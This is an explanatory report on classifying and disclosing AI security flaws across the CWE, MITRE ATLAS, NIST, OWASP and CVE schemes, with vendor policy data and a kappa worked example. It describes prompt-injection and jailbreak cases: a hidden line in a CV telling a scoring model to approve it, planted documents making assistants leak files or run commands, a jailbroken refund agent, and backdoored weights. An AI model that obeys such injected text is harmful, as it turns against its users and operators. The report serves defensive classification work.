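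CVE Find's copy of the CWE-1434 entry, *CWE-1434 Detail*, cites research on code-writing models that invent the names of software packages. An attacker who notices that a model keeps inventing the same name can publish malicious software under it and wait for developers to install it. The model's temperature setting contributed to the flaw if a different temperature would have made the model invent fewer names.

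This entry is hard to apply consistently. The definition gives no threshold for an unacceptable error rate, and a temperature that suits a poetry generator could be unsafe in a program that writes firewall rules. The extended description also confuses running a model with training it. It says these settings affect a model's learning rate and can stop training from converging, but changing the temperature of a finished model has no effect on how it learned. CVE Find's copy of the entry notes that someone testing a product without access to its code may see the harm and never learn that a setting caused it.

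MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* prohibits analysts from labelling a flaw with 1446 itself, because a category is an informal grouping and doesn't describe a mistake. They have to choose one of the entries under it, or an ordinary weakness if the flaw only happens to be in an AI product. The groupings also overlap. CWE-1426, CWE-1427 and CWE-1434 also appear in category 1447, which is meant for general weaknesses that also occur in products without AI, though building unsafe prompts for a language model seems to require a product that uses one. Using the two categories to count AI-specific and general weaknesses would count these three twice.

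In its note on category 1446, MITRE says it is "still difficult to distinguish common AI/ML related attacks from the underlying weaknesses". Researchers have focused more on attacks and on how AI systems work than on the mistakes that make the attacks possible. MITRE says efforts to fill this gap are in their early stages.

People disagree about how much of the difficulty is specific to AI. In a blog post about the CWE working group, Cisco argues that AI systems generally don't separate control (the instructions) from data (the material to be processed), and that this makes their weaknesses harder to find and manage. MITRE thinks the distinction may matter less than many AI researchers believe. CWE describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, so an entry can apply whether the behaviour comes from code, configuration or training data.

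MITRE is right that this is enough to name a weakness, but an accurate entry does not always give engineers a dependable fix, because a language model reads instructions and data in the same way.

MITRE released CWE 5.0 on 28 October 2026. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), the release adds 16 weaknesses and renames categories "groupings", because users kept confusing categories with classes, which are very general weaknesses. The new version can also record stages of AI development, one of the properties that NIST uses to sort attacks. For example, the updated entry for CWE-1427 lists training as one point at which the weakness can arise. MITRE also published version 4.21 in the old format because the new one breaks some existing software.

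### How an entry gets in

Outsiders can propose CWE entries, and AI-related proposals go to the CWE AI Working Group. MITRE's *CWE Community WGs & SIGs* explains that people from the CWE and CVE communities set up the group to find and fix gaps in CWE's coverage of AI. Anyone can ask to join by email. According to Cisco, proposals arrive through a public GitHub repository, the group discusses them, and MITRE's content team publishes the finished entry in a numbered release. CISA sponsors CWE, and MITRE runs it through a research centre it operates for the US Department of Homeland Security.

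CWE-1427 began with a proposal from a GitHub contributor in March 2023, according to the history in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a copy of the entry kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. Another contributor sent a proposal that August, and Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted a third in June 2024. The working group gave feedback over several meetings. The entry appeared about twenty months after the first proposal, in version 4.16, which was out by 11 December 2024 according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2024). CWE-1434 came from within MITRE and still took more than fourteen months, from June 2024 to September 2025. CWE-1426 had appeared earlier, in version 4.15, according to *MITRE Adds AI-Related Weaknesses to the CWE Framework* by the security vendor PointGuard AI.

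This is slow for AI, but haste would cause problems too, because developers and scanning tools may use a CWE entry for decades and withdrawing a bad one disrupts all of them. In September 2026, MITRE also announced a Cross-Domain Special Interest Group to bring together its work on software, hardware and AI. The group plans monthly one-hour meetings for core members and quarterly workshops for everyone else.

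ATLAS now publishes monthly, and its website has a process for proposing techniques, mitigations and case studies. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 organisations for their part in the recent expansion. Five are banks: Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. Others, including CrowdStrike and Fortinet, sell security products or services. The list also includes Microsoft, Siemens and the hospital company HCA Healthcare. These organisations know what attackers do to large companies that use AI. The 16 do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which are better placed to see attacks on the models themselves.

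NIST's process is closer to academic publishing. People from NIST, the American and British government AI institutes, Northeastern University and Cisco wrote the catalogue after reviewing the research literature, consulting experts and taking public comments on a draft. OWASP relies on volunteers from the security industry.

### The same five attacks in four catalogues

The table below uses the 2025 editions of the NIST and OWASP catalogues and version 4.20 of CWE. "Split" means a catalogue divides the attack between entries, and "merged" means the attack shares an entry with something else.

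| Attack | NIST taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP list for language models | CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Split: indirect injection has its own identifier | One technique, with direct and indirect subtechniques | Risk 1, Prompt Injection | CWE-1427, though indirect cases may belong elsewhere |
| Jailbreak | Merged with prompt injection, under misuse | Its own technique | Merged with prompt injection | Missing |
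| Adversarial example | Split: evasion and black-box evasion, for predictive AI only | Split: making the altered input, and using it to evade a model | Missing as a separate risk | CWE-1039 |
| Data poisoning | Split into five identifiers by method and aim | One main technique, Poison Training Data | Merged with model tampering in risk 4 | No AI-specific entry |
| Model extraction | One identifier, for predictive AI only | A subtechnique of stealing information through a model's query interface | Merged into risk 10, Unbounded Consumption | No AI-specific entry |

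ATLAS covers all five, while the AI-specific part of CWE covers only two, as MITRE's note would suggest. An observer can describe what an attacker did without knowing why it worked, but a CWE entry requires agreement on what the builders should have done differently. For a jailbreak, that could be better training, a filter on the output or stricter limits on who can use the model, and the lack of each would be a different weakness.

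Some of NIST's gaps come from its division between predictive and generative AI, which was easier to draw when the two kinds of system did different work. Under predictive AI, a doctored photograph that fools a traffic-sign classifier is an evasion attack. Generative AI has no evasion entry, so if the same photograph is used to fool a chatbot that accepts images, the analyst has to use the predictive entry or call the photograph a prompt injection.

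The merged entries also affect counts. A company that tallies its incidents by OWASP risk could not later separate jailbreaks from prompt injections.

### One scheme, or several with links between them

Mismatches like these are the main argument for a single scheme. Chang and colleagues built Cisco's integrated framework, which combines security and safety in one taxonomy, because each existing catalogue covers only part of the subject. A company using it could file a jailbreak, a poisoned dataset and a harmful answer without first deciding which team should handle each one. This would help with jailbreaks, which have no entry in CWE and are merged with prompt injection in two of the other catalogues.

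The AI Risk Repository, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combines earlier work on a larger scale. It sorts hundreds of risks from dozens of frameworks into seven broad domains. Policymakers can use it to check whether a proposed law has overlooked a risk. But it puts attacks on AI systems in one subdivision of one domain, which is far too coarse for an engineer trying to repair a flaw.

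The history of CWE suggests that merging has drawbacks at any scale. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, some descriptions of software flaws before CWE focused on the method of attack or the consequences instead of the condition that made the attack possible. This made it harder to compare tools and pass lessons back to developers. MITRE's researchers began sorting out the confusion by grouping more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 types. A merged AI scheme that listed attacks, mistakes and harms together would risk the same confusion.

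The security assistant example shows what information such a list could lose. The adversary used one technique, indirect prompt injection, but the company may have made three mistakes. Its software mixed retrieved text with instructions (CWE-1427 or a similar weakness), let the assistant downgrade alerts without approval (CWE-250, unnecessary privileges) and accepted the assistant's conclusion unchecked (CWE-1426). Different people could fix each mistake, and fixing any one of them might have prevented the downgrade. Separate catalogues with links between them can record all three mistakes, while a single label would leave out at least two.

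Some of these links already exist. CWE-250 now lists "Excessive Agency" as another name for running with unnecessary privileges, so a developer who sees the term in OWASP's list can find the matching weakness, which is much older than language models. In version 4.18, MITRE changed parts of CWE to connect it more closely with D3FEND, its catalogue of defensive techniques. CWE 5.0 lets MITRE record that two weaknesses overlap and explain how any two entries are related.

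Links between catalogues need maintenance because ATLAS changes every month and OWASP's ranks move with each edition, so a mapping between them can be out of date within weeks. Software cannot translate one catalogue into another on its own, because a technique may exploit several weaknesses and someone has to examine the product to see which ones it has. Linked catalogues are still the better choice for records that many organisations share, but a merged scheme makes more sense inside one company, which can change its categories whenever it likes.

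### Choosing a catalogue

The best catalogue depends on what the reader of the record has to do. CWE is best for an engineer who will repair the product, or for a CVE record, and the best entry is the most specific one that describes the cause, even if it has nothing to do with AI. ATLAS suits a team that has to detect or rehearse an attack. NIST's taxonomy gives the widest coverage of attacks, which makes it best for planning tests across different kinds of AI system or for writing policy. OWASP's list is best for deciding what to teach developers first, provided that anyone who cites it gives the year.

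A record for both defenders and engineers should give the ATLAS technique and the CWE weakness in separate fields, because outside researchers often know only the technique. Alec Summers, who leads the CVE and CWE projects at MITRE, said in Help Net Security's *The case for fixing CWE weakness patterns instead of patching one bug at a time* (2026) that people sometimes choose a weakness by its outcome instead of its cause, especially when they are new to the work. He considers mappings from the organisations that assign CVE identifiers generally more valuable, because they know the flaw directly and have access to the product. A researcher who has hijacked an assistant from outside should therefore name the technique, describe what happened and leave the weakness blank until the vendor has found the cause.

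## Deciding whether a reported AI flaw gets a CVE identifier

A prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a platform where companies store code and track tasks, entered the CVE list on 13 February 2025. An attacker could use the flaw to read a private issue, a task or bug report that only certain people should see. GCVE's *CWE 1427* lists the flaw as CVE-2024-3303, with three ranges of affected versions and the weakness type CWE-1427. Another company that received a report of nearly the same attack on its own AI assistant could have good reasons to refuse an identifier.

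The decision belongs to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), usually the company that makes the product. The program's rules leave a lot to the CNA's judgement, but they bear on five questions, which are easiest to answer in this order:

1. Does the flaw break a security property?
2. Which component contains it?
3. Whose product is that component?
4. Can anyone outside the company act on a record?
5. Is the flaw specific to this product?

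### What the rules say on each question

The CVE Program's 2024 rules exclude behaviour that has no security impact. Their three examples of impact are an attacker gaining access, a target becoming less available, and someone violating a security policy in another way. A chatbot getting a historical date wrong does not qualify, but the GitLab flaw clearly does because it exposed private text.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests has a policy, but it may not be a *security* policy. The closest rule concerns "detection bypass", such as getting malware past a virus scanner. Under that rule, a CNA shouldn't treat a bypass as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. By analogy, getting a request past a chatbot's content filter would not usually count, but it might if the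 developer had promised that the filter would catch that request.

The most relevant rule for deciding which component gets the identifier covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use it, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier; otherwise, they all share one. For example, if a company can use a language model safely by limiting what the model can read, every assistant without those limits has its own vulnerability. A CNA that thinks no limits are good enough would have to issue a single identifier for all the assistants built on that model. Security researchers disagree about whether such limits are enough, and when a CNA is uncertain, the rules favour separate identifiers, which in practice means assigning them to the applications.

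A CNA that learns of a flaw in a component it uses must notify the component's supplier and give the supplier the first chance to assign an identifier, if the supplier is also a CNA. The company behind an assistant would therefore have to report a flaw in the model to the model's developer, who might reply that the flaw is in the assistant. Under the rules, other CNAs should accept a supplier's finding that a vulnerability exists, but no such rule covers a denial. In one non-AI dispute that the CVE Program's board discussed, a vendor and another CNA disagreed about whether a report described a vulnerability, and the other CNA published a record.

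CNAs should not assign CVE identifiers for products that were never publicly available. If the company in the earlier example built its security assistant only for its own staff, the flaw that hid a serious alert would not get an identifier, even though it would be a real vulnerability.

Under the 2024 rules, a CNA should disclose a vulnerability and assign it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if it requires "action or risk assessment" by anyone other than the supplier or CNA. A harmful flaw can therefore qualify even if outsiders can't act on it. The GitLab case was simple because customers who ran their own copies had to upgrade. The rules also provide a special tag for products that exist only as online services, which implies that these products can have records too.

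Finally, the flaw has to be specific enough for someone to fix it independently of others. "Language models are open to prompt injection" describes a class of attack, so an administrator can't look up which version fixes it. GitLab's record, by contrast, lists 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as the versions that fix the problem.

A CNA that still can't decide after a reasonable effort should "err on the side of assignment". The stated purpose is to let people discuss a "Vulnerability-like" issue under a shared name, even if they later conclude that it wasn't a vulnerability. The rules also forbid CNAs from basing a decision solely on the type of technology, including AI.

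### The CVE Program's attempts at guidance

That ban on judging by technology was new in 2024. At a workshop that October, the people presenting the revised rules summed it up as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!", according to the CVE Program's notes (2024). The ban was harder to apply to cases like one in the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Session Summaries 2024* (2024), which describes a session where Erick Galinkin discussed language models that write vulnerable code. If a programmer ships that code, the programmer's product has a vulnerability, but it is much less clear that the model has one too.

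The program already had an AI Working Group, formed in August 2024 according to Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*. By December the group had 30 members and had written a survey asking what people considered "CVE-able" in AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) record one board member warning that outside organisations might define the scope of CVE for AI if the program didn't do so soon.

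The survey asked members for their general views and for specific cases in which they would assign an identifier. In January 2025, the program called the results "surprisingly mixed". The respondents already had a definition of a vulnerability, so a new definition alone was unlikely to make them agree. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025), the group planned a series of blog posts on terminology, case studies and how to read the existing rules when a product contains AI. The board had favoured blog posts partly so that formal guidance would not surprise CNAs.

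The group's guidance went online on 18 February 2025, after its counterpart at CWE had commented on it. The CVE Program asked CNAs and other AI groups for feedback. GitLab's record had come out five days earlier, so that identifier was assigned without published guidance.

By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It focused on prompt injection and model-loading bugs like the one in PyTorch. The CVE Program's board had not decided whether to publish it as a white paper or a blog post. Board members broadly supported a related proposal to put case studies on the CVE website, with CNAs supplying examples. The case studies could help more than the playbook, because a CNA could compare a puzzling report with a decision someone had already made and defended.

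The CVE Program does not appear to have published a final playbook. Its *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) list decision trees, weakness mapping and severity scores among the main topics of a workshop three weeks later, but not flaws in AI products. The program's July 2026 forum dealt with flaws that AI tools find in other software, though some participants told the program that standards and categories still had gaps. The pilot that lets AI companies assign identifiers to flaws their models find leaves the existing rules in force, according to the program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*.

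### Should a model ever have its own identifier?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the most detailed case against assigning CVE identifiers to models. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, would ask whether the model in a proposed record has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects the answers to be "no" in almost every case, because attackers who can query any model without restriction can try to copy it, fool it or extract its training data.

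NVIDIA compares a model to a database under attack by blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts the contents one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the application is at fault for passing it unchecked queries. On this view, a company that exposes a model without access controls, monitoring or limits on its output makes the same kind of mistake.

The comparison is helpful, but a language model, unlike a database, has no dependable way to keep commands and data apart. An application developer can limit the damage from an injected instruction but can't remove the cause.

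NVIDIA also relies heavily on the fact that a model under attack is only applying its parameters as trained. A program with a memory error also runs its code exactly as written, and nobody accepts that as a reason to deny it an identifier. The test is whether the result violates a security policy. NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition covers confidentiality, integrity and availability but omits the clause about violating "an explicit or implicit security policy", which most helps the case for giving models CVE records.

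The argument from usefulness is much better. A record saying that one image classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples would be true of nearly every image classifier, and no reader would know what to install instead. The GitLab record is useful because it lists the application and its versions.

NVIDIA allows one possible exception, for weights that an attacker has backdoored by poisoning the training data. Those weights are a particular file that people can identify and stop using. The CVE rules allow a CNA to treat a product modified to be malicious as a vulnerability, but they rule out identifiers for general-purpose malicious code. A tampered copy of a popular model is therefore more likely to qualify than a model that a criminal built to be malicious. NVIDIA thinks that checking where a model came from would often work better than a CVE identifier, even for backdoored weights.

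NVIDIA's position is a good default, but a hypothetical case suggests that there should be more exceptions. Suppose a company releases version 1.0 of a model for anyone to download, and fifty companies each build an application that uses it. A researcher then finds a string of nonsense characters that reliably makes the model ignore its developer's instructions. The string doesn't work on other models, and retraining removes the problem in version 1.1. All fifty companies could learn what to replace from one record for the model, while separate records for each application would take longer to write and would probably miss some of them. The case passes NVIDIA's own test of usefulness even though it involves no poisoning, so the test is a better guide than the short list of exceptions NVIDIA draws from it.

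### Jailbreaks and flaws on the company's own servers

Under its November 2025 policy, OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that users must act to resolve, but generally not to "server-side issues", meaning flaws on its own computers. Eligible flaws must be exploitable and important. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its usage policies, and asks people to report them through separate safety channels.

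If OpenAI fixes a flaw on its own server, customers have nothing to install and scanners have nothing to look for. This is a practical argument against assigning a CVE identifier, since another record would add to a list that is already growing faster than many security teams can read it.

Whether a flaw gets a CVE identifier can depend on how the customer receives the product, even when the attack is the same. For example, a hidden instruction in a document might make a coding assistant send a private file to an attacker. Under OpenAI's policy, this flaw would be a good candidate for an identifier if the customer had installed the assistant as a program, but generally not if the customer used it through a website, though the customer loses the same file in both cases.

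The hardest case for OpenAI's policy is a leak that customers need to investigate. Suppose a hosted assistant shows some customers' conversations to strangers for a week, and the company fixes it within an hour of finding out. No one has to install anything, but the affected customers may need to change passwords they pasted into conversations or notify their own clients. The CVE rules recommend disclosure and an identifier for flaws that require this sort of "action or risk assessment". Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would publish CVE records for cloud flaws that need no customer action, and Google followed with a similar scheme. OpenAI could do the same without changing its policy, because the word "generally" in it allows exceptions.

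If OpenAI declines and the flaw is public, a researcher has another option. A company that states in advance that it will not assign CVE identifiers gives up its right of first refusal, so the decision passes to a Root. It isn't obvious whether a policy of "generally" not assigning them counts as such a statement.

Excluding jailbreaks is easier to defend. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) report in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that Google rejects them because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because it may be impossible to prevent completely. The second reason is irrelevant under the CVE rules, which recommend identifiers whether or not a fix exists. The first is stronger, because a user who gets a chatbot to write something offensive has not gained access to anyone else's data.

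Whether a jailbreak warrants a CVE identifier depends on what the system can do. If a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds, a customer might jailbreak it into refunding a purchase that never happened. This falsifies the shop's records, so the effect reaches well beyond the customer's session. If the shop or its supplier filed the report under "jailbreak" and sent it to a safety team, they would be deciding the case by its label before anyone asked what the attacker gained.

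### One test for every flaw, or a separate list for AI

Cases like the refund agent support the view that only the broken security property matters. On this view, as Piao and colleagues describe it, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether the attacker injected it into a database query or a language model. This view requires no special theory of AI flaws and fits the rule against deciding by type of technology.

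Asking whether a flaw breaks a security property works less well for training data that a model has memorised. Suppose an attacker gets a model to recite a stranger's phone number. This breaks confidentiality, so the answer should be yes. But other models may recite other people's numbers, the developer may be unable to remove one number without retraining, and a record listing every application built on the model would help very few people. The CNA would still have to decide which product to name and how many identifiers to issue, so the other four questions still need answers.

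Others want a separate system. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) argue that the usual process for disclosing software flaws fits machine learning badly, because claims about a model have to be statistically valid and concerns about bias and trustworthiness extend beyond security. For example, a researcher who changes the name on one CV and sees the score fall in a model that ranks job applicants has learned very little, but the same test on a thousand CVs could reveal a serious defect. The evidence would include a sample size and an error rate, which CVE records aren't designed to hold.

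*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities. Its premise is that CVE, CWE and the National Vulnerability Database suit static flaws in code but do not account for flaws that emerge from a model's behaviour or training data.

The GitLab record is the best evidence against that premise. It describes a flaw in how a product handled a language model, and the ordinary system gave the flaw an identifier, a weakness type and a list of affected versions. If the flaw had gone to a separate AI database, GitLab's customers would have had to watch two lists, and US agencies could not have included it in a patching system that depends on CVE numbers. *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, takes the opposite side and argues for new AI vulnerability standards within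 trusted frameworks such as the CVE Program.

A separate track makes most sense for defects such as the biased ranking model, where there may be no attacker and no broken security property. For flaws that do break a security property, it would mostly create duplicates. Companies might also use the separate channel for reports they don't want to deal with. Piao and colleagues found that eight vendors, including OpenAI, Dropbox and GitHub, direct AI issues to a form, an email address or a feature in the product, and pay nothing for reports sent that way. Google's separate programme for abuse reports is better in this respect because it offers rewards.

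### What AI vendors accept

Those findings come from a study of 264 companies with substantial AI products. Piao and colleagues chose the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, then searched bug bounty platforms, company websites and standard security contact files for their disclosure policies. They found policies for 168 companies. The other 96 (36%) had no visible way to report a flaw.

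Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Across their policies, the researchers counted how often each type of report was explicitly in or out of scope:

| Type of report | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
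| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that their policies defined by the harm caused. No policy excluded flaws in data access or authorisation, while those that addressed jailbreaks and hallucinations mostly excluded them. A researcher who has used prompt injection to read another customer's files would therefore do well to report unauthorised data access and mention prompt injection as the method. Policies were evenly split on output flaws, which is harder to interpret because the category includes both offensive text and output that could compromise a system.

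The vendors' reasons for exclusion match several of the five questions. Eight said the reports showed too little impact, and seven said the behaviour was expected. Five cited problems reproducing the result. Two said they could not patch the problem, which is an understandable reason not to pay a bounty but would be a poor reason to refuse a CVE identifier.

That difference limits what the study can show about identifiers, because a company can pay for a report and never publish a record. The table also counts statements in policies, not decisions about real reports. Piao and colleagues put 115 vendors in a "silent" group, including Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor's policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Of the 103 vendors in the "restrictive" group, 96 had no reporting channel and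 only seven explicitly refused AI reports. One of the seven, the Brazilian bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary.

The study gives some support to a separate track for harmful content. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public AI incidents that the researchers linked to these vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted such reports. The real gap could be smaller, because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which includes visible harms more often than less noticeable break-ins. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track these harms through dedicated safety channels, but don't argue that vendors should treat them as vulnerabilities.

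### What reached the CVE list

Maugeri studied flaws that had already received CVE identifiers, using about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025. He classified them with a system of several language-model agents, in which one agent proposed a label and another criticised it. The system sorted the records into non-AI, supply chain and adversarial groups, then matched the adversarial ones to NIST's taxonomy.

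About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, concerned AI. Two-thirds of those, 1.05% of the full list, were traditional flaws in the software used to build and run AI. The adversarial group made up the other 0.52%, or fewer than 700 records in about five years. Records with adversarial implications became more common from 2024, but some of NIST's categories still had few records.

These figures fit the view of NVIDIA and the AI Working Group that most problems arise in the software around a model. They would also fit if CNAs routinely rejected reports about models. A study of published records can't distinguish the two explanations, because rejected reports don't appear on the list. Distinguishing them would require a sample of the reports researchers submitted, including those the CNAs rejected.

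The small percentages are also sensitive to classification errors. If the classifier wrongly labelled 0.5% of the unrelated records as adversarial, it would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as all the adversarial cases Maugeri reports. Short CVE descriptions make such errors more likely. For example, "An attacker can read private data" could describe a database bug or a prompt injection. Maugeri recommends including the full advisories and related weakness entries in future analyses.

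### Measuring whether assessors agree

The CVE Program could measure how much its members' judgements differ by giving the same reports to different assessors and comparing their answers. Cohen's kappa is a better measure than raw agreement because it corrects for answers that match by chance. It is 1 when two assessors always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict.

Here is an invented case. Two assessors each decide whether 20 AI reports should get a CVE identifier:

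| | Second assessor says yes | Second assessor says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor says yes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First assessor says no | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

They agree on 13 of the 20 reports:

(6 + 7) ÷ 20 = 0.65

The first assessor says yes to 50% of the reports and the second to 45%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes 0.50 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the time, and both would say no 0.50 × 0.55 = 27.5% of the time. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement on half the reports. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

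(0.65 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.30

So 65% agreement is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For comparison, two of the researchers in the study by Piao and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.816 when they independently coded 100 passages from vendors' policies. Labelling what a policy says is easier than deciding whether a flaw is a vulnerability, so a CNA shouldn't necessarily expect to match that figure.

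The correction matters even more when one answer is rare. Suppose both assessors say yes to 1 report and no to 16. Of the remaining 3, one assessor alone says yes to 2 and the other alone says yes to 1. Raw agreement rises to 85%, but kappa is only 0.32, because two people who reject nearly every report will agree on most of them by chance.

Twenty reports are also too few for a firm conclusion. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for kappa in the first example runs from about −0.12 to 0.72, or from no real agreement to fairly good agreement. With 200 reports and the same proportions, it would narrow to about 0.17 to 0.43. A high kappa also does not prove that the decisions are right, since two assessors who wrongly reject every flaw in a hosted service will agree perfectly on those flaws.

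Assessors should record their answer to each of the five questions as well as their final decision, so that reviewers can see where they disagreed. If most of the seven disagreements were about whose product contained the flaw, the program would need a clearer rule for companies that build on someone else's model, but that rule would not help if most were about whether a jailbreak breaks a security policy.

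## Classifying prompt injection

Two assessors can agree that an AI assistant leaked a private file and that the leak should get a CVE identifier, but disagree about which mistake caused it. One might attribute the leak to the model following instructions in a document. The other might attribute it to the software that passed the document to the model, or to the company that let the assistant send files to strangers.

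The disagreement over how to classify prompt injection stems from how language models process text. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Developers can put markers around the untrusted parts, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence. Developers can also train the model to favour their instructions, but this only makes it less likely to follow instructions in other text.

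In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. An engineer would regard the scoring request as an instruction and the CV as data, but the model processes both as text that affects which token comes next.

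Prompt injection is hard to define as a weakness type, because a weakness type should separate faulty products from sound ones. A programmer who mixes untrusted input into a database query has made an avoidable mistake. But an assistant that summarises email has to put the email in its prompt, so even a well-designed one mixes trusted and untrusted text.

### CWE-1427 and its parent

CWE-1427 is "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". A product has this weakness if it builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing user input from the developer's instructions. This definition places the fault in how the product constructs the prompt. MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an alternative term but calls the term attack-oriented, and notes that other weaknesses can also let an attacker modify a prompt.

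The proposals that began in 2023 became a published entry on 19 November 2024. MITRE has revised it four times since, most recently in October 2026, and CIRCL's copy still lists the entry as "Incomplete".

The entry's parent, or more general weakness, is CWE-77, command injection. CWE-77 covers products that build a command from outside input without neutralising its "special elements". In a command language, these are characters such as the semicolon, which can end one command and start another. In one of the entry's examples, MITRE notes that the prompt effectively acts as a command to the chatbot. That is a fair description of the danger, but the remedy for CWE-77 does not work for prompts. It relies on the programmer listing the special characters and making them harmless, and no such list is possible for English because an attacker can phrase an instruction as a polite request, a story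 or a note to a colleague.

The entry's advice is inconsistent, because MITRE warns that a model often can't tell which instructions are malicious but rates cleaning the input as highly effective. The rating is justified in the first example, where a program asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries and an attacker adds a further request to one of the entry numbers. The program can stop this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. In the second example, a joke-telling agent has a secret in its instructions and reveals it on request. Telling the agent to refuse helps, but MITRE recommends keeping the secret out of the prompt. An email assistant can't restrict its input to a fixed format, so it can only use remedies like those in the second example.

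In mid-November 2026, CIRCL listed 29 CVE records that cite CWE-1427, up from 19 in an earlier list whose newest record dated from 15 October. That is still far fewer than the several hundred adversarial AI records that Maugeri estimated for 2021 to 2025. Some of those records concern other attacks, and many are older than CWE-1427, but assessors can also classify prompt injection under other weakness types.

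Some flaws filed under CWE-1427 don't seem to belong there. The tracking site Vuln.today lists one there in Johnson Controls software that lets an attacker's file load ahead of the legitimate one. The flaw has no apparent connection to language models. Someone may have mistyped CWE-427, which covers this kind of flaw.

### Is a jailbreak a prompt injection?

OWASP's 2025 list classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the input makes a model disregard its safety protocols entirely.

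NIST's 2025 taxonomy defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. A jailbreak is an attack by the system's own user to get around restrictions on its output. An attack can be both, but neither category includes the other. David C's definition of prompt injection is close to NIST's, because it focuses on developers who combine their instructions with untrusted content and then trust the response.

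Someone might download a model, run it with no application around it and get it to explain how to make a poison. This is a prompt injection under OWASP's definition but only a jailbreak under NIST's, because there was no trusted prompt to inject anything into. However, NIST's index puts prompt injections and jailbreaks under the same misuse identifier.

CWE-1427 is also ambiguous about jailbreaks. Its mapping note warns that a jailbreak may have a different root cause and need a different entry, but its list of consequences includes a model using racial slurs, which is a typical result of a jailbreak.

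NIST's written definitions are the better basis for a vulnerability record because they separate two attacks that usually have different victims. In a jailbreak, a user normally tries to get around the developer's rules, while an injection can make the assistant act against its own user. The difference matters when a vendor's policy excludes jailbreaks, as OpenAI's does. If the people sorting reports use OWASP's definition loosely, they could reject a report of stolen email as a jailbreak. Both labels can still apply to the same attack, as when a planted document causes a model to ignore its safety training and then send out a file.

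### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection can be treated as a single category because the model fails in the same way whether the attacker types the text or plants it in a web page. But the attacker, the victim and the available defences differ, which is a reason to use two categories. A company can require its users to log in and suspend those who misbehave, but it can't suspend the author of every web page its assistant reads.

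In its mapping note for CWE-1427, MITRE advises assessors to consider another weakness when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it shouldn't have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Assessors often use CWE-1427 for these cases anyway. For example, VulnCheck, a security company that assigns CVE identifiers, applied it to flaws in two AI agents, Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, that are described as indirect prompt injections in the titles of their records.

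A flaw in the task manager Vikunja is hard to classify as either direct or indirect prompt injection. According to CIRCL's copy of the record, a project member could put instructions in a project title or task description, and another developer's coding agent would then load the text into the part of its prompt reserved for authoritative instructions. The attacker is a legitimate user with write access, which suggests direct injection, but the instructions reach the victim's agent through stored content, which suggests indirect injection.

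The direct and indirect labels are also poor indicators of severity. A direct injection in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product, revealed the assistant's hidden instructions and scored 4.3 under CVSS version 3.1. The indirect injection in Vibe-Trading let an attacker run commands with full control of the machine and scored 8.8, but most of the difference in scores comes from what each agent could do. A single prompt injection category with a separate field for the route, like the subtechniques in MITRE ATLAS, would preserve the useful distinction without forcing cases like Vikunja's under the wrong label.

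### Model, prompt or permissions

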